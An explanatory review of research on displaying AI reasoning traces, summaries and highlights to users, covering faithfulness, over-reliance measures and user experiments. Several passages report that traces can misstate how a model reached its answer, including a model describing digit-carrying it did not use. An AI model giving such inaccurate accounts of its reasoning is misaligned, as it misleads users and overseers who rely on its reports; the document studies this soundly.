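# Showing AI reasoning traces to users: misplaced trust, key steps, highlighting and summaries

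## What a reasoning trace is and what users can be shown

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are two early and well-known examples. On a mathematics problem, the trace usually resembles scratch work in which the model restates the question, tries a method, carries out calculations, and often adds remarks such as "wait" or "let me check". Some products show users the whole trace, and others show a shortened version or only the answer.

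What users are shown matters because language models produce wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and users often cannot check an answer themselves. A trace might help them notice a mistake, but it might also make a wrong answer look well founded.

### How a model produces a trace

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. A reasoning model generates the trace this way first, and then the answer. The trace can influence the answer because the model generates the answer from text that includes the trace.

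The extra text improves answers partly because it lets the model work through more steps. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that one pass through the network has a fixed depth, while many problems need more successive steps as they get larger. Writing lets the model record a partial result and use it in the next pass. The paper cites a theorem that, in an idealised case, a model allowed to write t tokens can imitate any computation of t steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

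Developers then train the model to use the trace well. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), which objects to calling such text "thinking", describes the usual cycle. The model receives a question, writes a trace, and ends with a marked answer. A program compares the answer with the known solution. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs ending in correct answers more likely and those ending in wrong answers less likely.

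DeepSeek's R1 is a convenient example because the company published how it trained the model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated to cover later models), the first version, R1-Zero, was rewarded only for reaching a correct result and following the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) acknowledged that R1-Zero's traces suffered from "poor readability, and language mixing". For R1 itself, the company added a stage of training on prepared examples and a reward for keeping to one language, then added rewards for helpfulness and safety in a last stage. R1's training therefore rewarded more than the answer, but the language reward concerned how the trace reads, and a trace in flawless English can still be wrong.

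Training that rewards a model only for a correct final answer doesn't measure whether a reader could follow the reasoning trace, or whether the trace records what settled the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, uses the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. Suppose a model attempts this twice. One trace is correct throughout, while the other gives the third side as 16 and then uses 13 in the final sum without comment. Both reach 30, so both earn the same reward, and training makes both ways of writing more likely. A third attempt that is correct until a slip in the last addition earns no reward for its correct steps.

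Experiments on mazes support the same point under tighter control. Kambhampati and colleagues summarise work from their group in which models learned to find paths from examples that included the full record of a standard search algorithm. Such records follow strict rules, so a program can check every line. When the researchers paired each record with the wrong maze during training, the models still found correct paths at a high rate. Further training that rewarded only the path raised accuracy again, while the validity of the records stayed very low. These were specialised models writing in a formal notation, so the result does not transfer directly to a general model writing English, but it shows that answers can improve even when the traces do not. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group, accepts that intermediate text helps performance but denies that it carries meaning for the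 end user.

That last claim goes further than the training argument requires. A model that has learned from human writing may well produce correct, readable steps that it actually uses, and in a long calculation it is hard to see where else the intermediate results would be stored. Kambhampati and colleagues allow for readable passages, but consider them accidental and no basis for trust. R1 also dates from early 2025, and newer models may have had training that applies directly to the text of the trace. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that a model's good answers are not enough reason to assume that its trace is a report to a reader.

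### Forms of display

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the trace from its "representation", the form in which a user sees it. The table shows the main forms, using invented texts for the triangle problem.

| Form | What the user sees | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30 cm. | The model's final answer |
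| Raw trace | Right triangle, legs 5 and 12. Need the third side. 25 plus 144 is 169. Root of 169 is 13. Wait, is that the longest side? Yes. 5 + 12 = 17, and 17 + 13 = 30. So 30 cm. | The model, before it answers |
| Reasoning summary | Found the third side (13 cm) with the Pythagorean theorem, then added the three sides. 30 cm. | Usually a second model, working from the trace |
| Post-hoc explanation | The answer is 30 cm because the legs give a third side of 13 cm, and 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. | A model that has the question and the answer but not the trace |
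| Highlighted trace | Right triangle, legs 5 and 12. Need the third side. 25 plus 144 is 169. **Root of 169 is 13.** Wait, is that the longest side? Yes. 5 + 12 = 17, and **17 + 13 = 30.** So 30 cm. | The model, with marks added according to a score |

A real raw trace is far longer. R1 can fill pages on a simple problem. This length is one reason a company might prefer to show something shorter, and commercial secrecy is another.

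A summary and a post-hoc explanation can look almost identical to users, but they are made from different inputs. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) include the prompts they used for both. For the summary, a second model received the trace and was told to condense it to its key events and outcomes in under 250 words. For the post-hoc explanation, a model received only the question and the predicted answer, and was told to explain why the answer was correct even when it was wrong. A post-hoc explanation made this way contains only reasons for the answer, so users cannot infer from its existence that the answer is right. The researchers also tried a two-sided version, with reasons for and against the answer.

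A highlighted trace keeps the full text and marks the parts that users should notice. The developer has to divide the trace into steps, which are sentences in some studies and paragraphs in others, and then decide which ones to mark. One option is to mark steps by importance, meaning how much a step changes the model's eventual answer. Researchers can estimate this by resampling, which means letting the model continue many times from the same point in the trace, with and without the step, and counting how often each answer results. Steps that don't change the likely answer are filler by this measure. A display that colours text by such a score is called a saliency map. Developers can also rearrange a trace instead of marking it. The *ReTrace* system (2025), for example, turns traces into interactive diagrams such as a timeline.

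### Soundness, faithfulness and help to the user

Three questions about a displayed trace are easy to confuse but need different tests: whether the text is sound, whether it is faithful, and whether it helps a person judge the answer.

A trace is sound if its steps are correct under the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Nwadike and colleagues call this validity and recommend mechanical checks where possible, such as redoing the arithmetic or verifying a proof. Soundness depends only on the text, so a mathematician could assess it without knowing what produced the text.

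Faithfulness is the degree to which the text reflects what determined the model's answer, so testing it requires access to the model. Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes to match. For example, someone could replace 13 with 14 in the triangle trace and let the model continue from there. If the model arrives at 31, it was using that step. If it still arrives at 30, the answer probably didn't come from the written 13.

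A text can pass either test and fail the other. Barez and colleagues recount an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. Inside the network, researchers found some features that act like a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60") and others that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a sound method but leaves out the lookup. Conversely, if a model miscalculates the third side as 14 and uses it to answer 31, its trace is unsound but quite faithful.

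Barez and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly. They require the steps to be correct, to affect the answer, and to disclose everything relevant that affected it. By that definition, the trace ending in 31 is not faithful. A definition that doesn't require correct steps suits the study of users better, because a person looking for mistakes would want to see an accurate record of them.

Whether a reasoning trace helps depends as much on the reader as on the text. Lim and colleagues observe that a trace can be accurate or faithful and still make an error hard to find. A correct step on the fourth page is of little use to someone who stops reading after the first. A careful reader can also be misled. In the trace that gives the third side as 16 and then uses 13 without explanation, a reader who notices the 16 has good reason to reject the answer, even though it is correct.

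An unfaithful explanation may still be useful. Barez and colleagues attribute this view to some researchers and give the example of a model that reaches a diagnosis by matching it to similar past cases, then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook argument whether or not the model used it. This is a reasonable defence of post-hoc explanations for readers who know enough to check them. It is much weaker for other readers, who can only judge whether the text is coherent, because text can be coherent even if its steps are unsound or the model didn't use them.

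The forms of display differ most when the answer is wrong. Suppose the model had written 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The raw trace contains the error, and anyone who adds the three numbers will find it. A summary might include the sum, or only the fact that the model added the sides. A post-hoc explanation, written to support 32, might repeat the wrong sum or omit it. A user shown only the answer has to redo the problem to check it.

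### Measuring reliance

To find out whether a display helps, an experimenter needs to know which answers were right and which of them users accepted. Palod and colleagues asked participants after each problem whether the AI's answer was correct, and a "yes" counts as acceptance. Their measures are these:

- Acceptance of right answers: the share of right answers that users accept. Palod and colleagues call this correct judgment.
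- Acceptance of wrong answers: the share of wrong answers that users accept. They call this misjudgment; over-reliance is the more common word for the behaviour.
- False trust: wrong answers accepted, divided by all answers accepted.

Discrimination is the ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and it shows in the gap between the two acceptance rates.

In an invented experiment, users see 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong. With display A, they accept 40 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones. With display B, they accept 40 right and 20 wrong. Display C makes them warier of all answers, and they accept 20 right and 10 wrong.

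| Display | Right accepted (of 50) | Wrong accepted (of 50) | False trust | Correct judgments (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 (80%) | 40 (80%) | 40/80 = 50% | 40 + 10 = 50 |
| B | 40 (80%) | 20 (40%) | 20/60 = 33% | 40 + 30 = 70 |
| C | 20 (40%) | 10 (20%) | 10/30 = 33% | 20 + 40 = 60 |

Users of A accept many answers, but they accept wrong ones as often as right ones. Users of B accept as many right answers as users of A and half as many wrong ones. A study that reported only how often users accept right answers could not distinguish A from B, and one that reported only how often they accept wrong answers could not distinguish B from C, although users of C reject 30 right answers. A study therefore has to report both rates.

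False trust also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are right and the acceptance rates for A and B stay the same. Users of A now accept 760 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so false trust is 5%. Users of B accept 760 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so it is 2.6%. The difference between the displays has shrunk from 17 percentage points to under 3. Palod and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at 50% to make such differences visible, but their false-trust figures are therefore a poor guide to the error rate users would meet with a more accurate model.

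Many studies also ask people how much they trust the system, for instance on a scale from 1 to 7. Suppose that users who see only the answer accept 25 right answers and 25 wrong ones and rate their trust at 4, and that the rating rises to 5 with either A or B. A higher rating would be natural in both cases, because total acceptance rises from 50 to 80 with A and to 60 with B. But users accept 15 more wrong answers with A and 5 fewer with B. The rating cannot reflect this difference, because it is a single number from people who do not know which answers were wrong. If ratings simply followed total acceptance, A would be rated higher than B even though it is the worse display.

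Some evidence suggests that ratings do behave this way. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people reasoning with planted flaws and found that they reported trusting it mainly when they agreed with the model's verdict, even if the reasoning was flawed. Stated preferences have a similar weakness. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, 50 participants compared six formats, and most often chose one that splits a problem into subproblems as the best for critical evaluation. That format also had the highest rate of false alarms, with participants reporting errors in 20.8% of its correct traces, against 7.7% for a plain step-by-step format. Ratings were still of some use, since the plain format also scored highest on willingness to rely on the reasoning. But the problems took about four steps each. The researchers also kept only problems that the model answered correctly in every format, so the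 experiment could not measure how often users accept a wrong answer.

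## Why coherent explanations persuade: theory and earlier experiments

Long before language models existed, psychologists studied why people accept statements and reasons without checking them. Their work suggests that people tend to believe what is easy to read, overestimate how well they understand things, and sometimes accept a reason that contains no information. Some researchers who worked on earlier AI systems instead suggest that people miss an AI's errors mostly because checking takes too much effort. The two explanations lead to different expectations about reasoning traces.

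### Ease of reading, felt understanding and empty reasons

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested its effect on belief with short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". They varied the colour of the text so that some statements were easier to read against a white background than others. Participants judged the harder ones true at about chance level, and the easier ones true more often. The colour of the text has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so the difference must have come from the ease of reading. A smoothly written explanation of an unfamiliar subject could have the same effect. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues interpret some of their results on reasoning traces this way in *Explaining Too Much?* (2026).

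The illusion of explanatory depth concerns people's views of their own knowledge. In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, participants rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. The ratings fell, apparently because writing exposed gaps that participants had not noticed. Someone who reads a neat derivation from an AI may likewise believe mistakenly that they have followed it, and will not find out unless they try to reproduce it. This is a guess, since the experiments did not test belief in someone else's explanation.

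The evidence on empty reasons comes mainly from an experiment at a copying machine in a New York university library. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. The experimenter gave no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed, calculated from the published proportions.

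| Request | Small favour | Large favour | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Empty reason | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Real reason | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones. Langer and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they thought people agree out of habit when a request comes with a reason, and attend to what the reason says only when the request would inconvenience them.

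Later accounts often leave out the large favours. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, cites two examples, a business book that calls "because" a magic word and a paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that describes almost any excuse as sufficient. Gelman, a statistician, also doubts the original result. Across all requests, the empty reason raised compliance by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in such an estimate) of about 11 points. The small-favour difference of 33 points has a standard error of 14, but Gelman regards it as one of many comparisons the researchers could have picked. The 1978 paper describes the comparison as planned, which answers part of that objection. However, the comparison still relies on groups of only 15 people, and an experimenter who knew the hypotheses ran half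 of the sessions.

*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984) reported an attempt at partial replication that also failed. It used copying machines again but with different wording, and people did respond to content, agreeing less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the 1978 results. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the popular one.

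Even if the original result holds, a person can let a stranger go first out of courtesy, without believing anything. The experiment is therefore weak support for the idea that any text in the form of an explanation will make users believe an AI's answer. Research on AI advice provides more direct evidence.

### Explanations from earlier AI systems

Before reasoning models, an AI explanation was usually a few highlighted words or a list of the factors that had influenced a prediction. Many studies found that people did better with such explanations than on their own. But in those studies the AI was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores.

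In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed that advantage by choosing questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people, of whom about 100 per condition remained after screening. Some participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words that had influenced the AI. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote short arguments, including plausible ones for wrong options.

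On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with the AI's answer and confidence. When an explanation of the AI's chosen answer was added, they scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on the other tasks either. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations simply made people agree with the AI more often.

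The exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's choice raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that its mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who may have learned to ignore the AI. Whether an explanation persuades people evidently depends on what they know. The LSAT result is probably more relevant to reasoning traces, since participants read a prose argument about a problem that many of them found hard. However, people wrote these arguments, which were at most two sentences long.

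The researchers also showed people the case for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

If people accept explanations out of habit, one remedy is to interrupt the habit. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation at once. Others used one of three designs that Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing functions, which made them decide on their own before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

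When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, participants followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI reached 49%, so the designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. For the full decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant change. Across all questions, whether the AI was right or wrong, the forcing designs made no significant difference to performance.

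The benefit was also uneven. When the AI's advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people who say they enjoy demanding thinking. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Across the whole sample, people who trusted the AI more or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The experiment cannot show what the explanations contributed, because nobody received advice without an explanation.

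### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, dispute the idea that over-reliance is a fixed habit of mind. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of being right, though not necessarily consciously. If reading an explanation takes about as much work as solving the problem, many people will do neither and accept the answer. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem.

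They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. An explanation was either a highlighted path on the maze or a list of directions beside it ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

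The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the largest ones, where solving the maze unaided was hard. People given written directions for the same path accepted more wrong answers than people shown the highlighted path, and did no better than people given no explanation. In another study, raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced over-reliance. When the display turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version.

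These results count against the claim that any explanation persuades, since the written directions did not raise acceptance of wrong answers either. But a list of turns is a poor substitute for a fluent argument, because it gives no reasons and is not written to sound convincing. The mazes also made checking easy, because every wrong answer came with a visible error that people could recognise without special knowledge. In real use, errors in explanations are often hidden and take special knowledge to recognise.

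Fok and Weld (2023) make the same point more strongly in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves individual decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

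Whether an explanation allows checking therefore depends on the question as well as the format. A highlighted path proves that a maze has a way out, but to check that the path is the shortest, the user would need the best path to every exit. An illegal path doesn't prove there is no way out, so a user who finds an error in the explanation may still have to solve the maze.

Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies, showing whether a person and an AI together outperformed either alone. The pair did so in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, the pair also outperformed either alone when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations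 allowed checking, and the studies' results were already known.

They regard faithfulness as largely irrelevant to a single decision, as in the example of the doctor and the textbook argument. They also object to a common way of scoring users. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, it is sensible to accept the AI's answer, yet a person who does so is scored as over-reliant on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong. A high rate of accepting wrong answers is therefore not always a sign of poor judgment. To show that a display did harm, an experiment has to compare it with another display or with the answer alone.

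Discrimination also has limits as a goal. If an AI is right 10% of the time and users can recognise every right answer, their discrimination is perfect. But a user who can solve half of the problems alone would still get only 10% + (90% × 50%) = 55% correct.

### Explanations written by language models

Unlike highlighted words, a language model's explanations are fluent prose on nearly any subject. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), a study led by Mark Steyvers at the University of California, Irvine, compared how confident people were in a model's answers with how often those answers were right. A person who is 90% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time has a calibration error of 30 percentage points. When people read the model's ordinary explanations, their calibration error was much larger than that of the model's internal confidence, mostly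 because they were very confident in answers that were often wrong. The model was also overconfident on multiple-choice questions, but less so than its readers.

Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. This is a concern for reasoning traces, which are far longer than ordinary explanations. The effect may not carry over, though, because readers who find a few extra sentences thorough may find several pages of scratch work confused. Steyvers is more optimistic about the wording, saying in a summary from UC Irvine (2025) that models could learn to write explanations that help people gauge uncertainty and tell right answers from wrong ones.

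*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined what in a model's response makes people rely on it. Participants first thought aloud while using a model to answer questions, and the researchers then tested the features that had seemed to matter. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources had the desired effect of increasing reliance on right answers and reducing it on wrong ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation also reduced over-reliance.

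The effect of sources fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a source gives users something to check outside the model's text. The effect of inconsistencies suggests that people read explanations rather than just noticing that one is present. But they noticed a failure of surface coherence, and a wrong explanation that is consistent throughout gives them no such warning. As Palod and colleagues point out, the questions also concerned general knowledge, which users can check on a web page more easily than the answer to a new physics problem.

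### Predictions for traces, summaries and highlights

Most of these theories predate displayed reasoning traces, so the predictions in the table are inferences from them.

| Display | If easy reading persuades | If the cost of checking decides | If only checkable explanations help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long raw trace | Less persuasive than a summary, because it is harder to read | Most users skip the checking, so they accept about as many wrong answers as with the answer alone | Helps readers who can find and test the decisive steps |
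| Summary | Users accept more right answers and more wrong ones | Users accept fewer wrong answers, but only if the summary keeps the error visible | Helps if it keeps the calculation or source that a reader needs |
| Highlighted trace | More persuasive than the plain trace if the marks make it easier to read | Users accept fewer wrong answers if the marks shorten the search for an error | Helps if readers can test the marked steps |

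If the illusion of explanatory depth applies here, summaries would persuade users more than full traces, because a summary can make users feel they understand without showing details that might undermine that feeling. People also tend to accept empty reasons. If the form of an explanation is enough to persuade them, even a trace copied from a different problem should make users more likely to accept an answer, at least when they see little at stake.

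Highlighting can reduce reading time without helping readers find mistakes. In the earlier triangle problem, suppose the trace adds 5, 12 and 13 and gets 32. Highlighting that sum would let a reader find the mistake in seconds. Highlighting "Root of 169 is 13" would also save reading time, but the reader would check a correct step and might accept the wrong answer with more confidence. A step's importance does not determine whether highlighting it is useful, because a step can have a large effect on the answer and still be correct.

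An experiment could distinguish between the theories by varying the reward, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with mazes. If effort is the obstacle, paying people more for correct judgments should make them accept fewer wrong answers when the trace contains arithmetic they can redo. Higher pay should help much less when the trace contains physics they could not follow even with more effort.

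## Experiments on trust in displayed reasoning

Two preprints from May 2026 report experiments in which people worked with real reasoning traces. In one, participants solved logic problems with an AI's help, and in the other, they judged whether an AI's answers to science problems were right. An earlier experiment, first reported in 2025, planted flaws in short pieces of reasoning to see which ones readers notice. The evidence on summaries is fairly consistent, but the two experiments with full traces had conflicting results.

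### Scores on logic problems

Fernandes and colleagues recruited 570 people in the United States and analysed the results of 559. Each participant worked on ten LSAT-style problems, displayed beside an AI chat. In one problem, they had to choose which of five statements most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. Participants had to consult the AI at least once per problem and could ask it further questions before choosing their own answer.

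The answer-only group saw only GPT-5's answer. The summary group saw GPT-5's reasoning summary and answer in a single message. The third group used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model (one that anyone can download and run), because its full traces are available and GPT-5's are not. This group saw the trace first and had to click a "Final Answer" button to see the answer. In an earlier workshop paper on the same experiment, Fernandes and colleagues explain that they wanted people to form a tentative answer of their own before seeing the AI's.

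The researchers chose problems on which both models scored five out of ten, so a participant who copied every AI answer would also score five.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
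| Enjoyment (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Average time (minutes) | 43 | 51 | 59 |

People who saw the full trace solved 0.72 fewer problems than people who saw only the answer. The difference is about half a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group) and is very unlikely to be due to chance. Fernandes and colleagues had registered the opposite prediction in advance, that any trace would improve scores.

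The summary made no measurable difference to scores. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that its true effect is within about 0.4 of a problem in either direction. But both the summary and the full trace raised trust by between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation, and raised enjoyment (ratings of how interesting, exciting and novel the chat was) by somewhat more. Participants with a summary took 16 minutes longer on average than those with only the answer, although they had extra rating questions after each problem.

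All three groups believed they had solved about eight problems. The full-trace group overestimated its score the most, by 2.44 problems, compared with 1.74 for the answer-only group. It solved fewer problems than the answer-only group but gave almost the same estimate, so its larger error comes entirely from its lower score.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In every group they were only 5 to 7 points more confident, on average, when they were right than when they were wrong, and the display did not significantly change this gap. The two groups that saw reasoning also rated their confidence in the model's answers, averaging 78 with the full trace and 77 with the summary, although half of the model's answers were wrong.

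Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people enjoyed the traces and took this enjoyment as a sign that they had done well, an idea they connect with processing fluency. People who enjoyed the chat more did overestimate their scores more, and trust made no clear additional difference once the analysis included enjoyment. However, trust and enjoyment were strongly correlated. Participants also rated both after finishing all ten problems, so people who believed they had done well may simply have rated the chat more favourably.

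#### Why scores fell

A lower score does not show whether people relied on the AI too much or too little. For example, one participant might accept all five of the AI's right answers and correct an average of about 0.5 of its five wrong ones. Another might change one right answer to a wrong one but correct an average of 1.5 of the wrong ones. Both would average about 5.5 correct answers out of ten. The first participant's main problem is over-reliance, while the second also lost marks by doubting the AI. Fernandes and colleagues do not report separate scores for problems the AI got right and wrong, so their results fit either pattern.

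Fernandes and colleagues favour over-reliance as the explanation, mainly because of how participants later described using the chat. They classified 35% of the full-trace group as using the AI as their main source of answers, against 28% of the summary group. One participant reported having "just followed exactly what it suggested". In the full-trace group, 21% worked out their own answer first and compared it with the AI's, against 29% of the summary group. Differences of this size between groups of fewer than 200 could be chance, and there is no comparable analysis for people who saw only the answer. The researchers also describe the full-trace group as performing at the level of the AI alone, but by their own test the group's average of 5.46 was significantly above the AI's score of 5.

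About a tenth of the full-trace group found the trace a burden. One person called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the AI to shorten its reasoning, which in effect produced a summary. These complaints suggest a simpler explanation for the lower scores, that reading the trace took attention away from the problem. Workload ratings do not support this, since they were about the same in all three groups, though people do not always judge accurately how much effort a task took.

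The full-trace group also differed from the others in ways unrelated to seeing a trace. It used a different model, and the two models may not have been equally good at answering follow-up questions, even though they scored equally on ten problems. Its participants also had to click a button to see the answer, and some may have already guessed it from the trace. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have encouraged independent thought, so the harm from the trace may be larger than it appears. But participants didn't have to write down a tentative answer before clicking, and they rarely mentioned the button in their comments.

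The comparison between the summary and the answer alone avoids these flaws because GPT-5 supplied both, so it is the experiment's most reliable result. On the problems tested, a summary made people trust and enjoy the AI more but didn't help them solve anything. The problems were unusual, though, because the researchers had deliberately included some that both models got wrong. People using a more accurate AI would meet fewer errors, and those errors might be easier to recognise.

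### Acceptance of right and wrong answers

Palod and colleagues asked participants to judge the AI's answers instead of giving their own. The questions were mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Participants were high-school graduates, whom the researchers expected to know enough to follow an explanation but too little to solve most of the problems.

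DeepSeek's R1 generated the answers and the traces. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. Everyone saw the same four problems, plus four drawn at random from a larger set. Participants earned a fixed 3 dollars plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers expected the session to take about 20 minutes, so people had little time to study a long trace.

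The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, is a simple measure of discrimination.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

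Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", increasing acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The table does not support this for traces. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who also saw a trace accepted 15 points more of the right answers and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. The claim fits post-hoc explanations slightly better, because acceptance of wrong answers rose by 4 points, but acceptance of right answers still rose more, by 14 points.

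Palod and colleagues' description of false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, also conflicts with their figures. They write that traces and post-hoc explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but it was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, and fell to 41.9% with the trace and 43.9% with the post-hoc explanation. In a footnote, they acknowledge the high figure and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw only the answer. That is plausible, but it means that every other display helped them at least a little.

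A more charitable reading is that people who see only an answer to a problem they cannot solve may be guessing, whereas people who accept a wrong answer after reading a trace may really believe it. The acceptance rate would be the same, but the second group would be harder to correct and more likely to act on the mistake. Participants rated their confidence in each judgement. Those ratings could test this idea, but the paper's main text does not report them.

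#### How certain the differences are

The main text uses the word "significantly" but reports no significance test. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements. If these were all independent, the difference between two percentages would have a standard error of about 7 points. The increase in accepted right answers with the trace is about twice that, which is suggestive. The reduction in accepted wrong answers with arguments for and against, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

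Differences in discrimination are even less certain. The trace raised the gap between the two acceptance rates from 6 points to 21, but the standard error of that change is about 10 points. The judgements are also not independent, since each person made eight of them and some people accept answers more readily than others. With only 25 people per group, the experiment cannot establish that traces improve discrimination. It provides no evidence that traces increase acceptance of wrong answers, but it also cannot rule out an increase of 10 points.

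#### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues prefer the two-sided explanation, which they describe as the only display that made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But the summary also did both, by smaller amounts. People shown the full trace were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people shown the two-sided explanation, and each group judged 60.4% of answers correctly. The two-sided explanation made people more cautious, so they accepted fewer answers overall than people shown the full trace.

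One of the problems shows why it might have this effect. Participants had to evaluate the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The AI correctly answered π²/4 − 2. Replacing x with −x and adding the result to the original integral removes the exponential and leaves an integral that standard methods can solve. Since the answer had no mistakes, the arguments against it listed mistakes that someone could make, such as treating an even function as odd or forgetting a factor of one half. Warnings like these apply to almost any calculation, so they may make readers doubt right answers as well as wrong ones.

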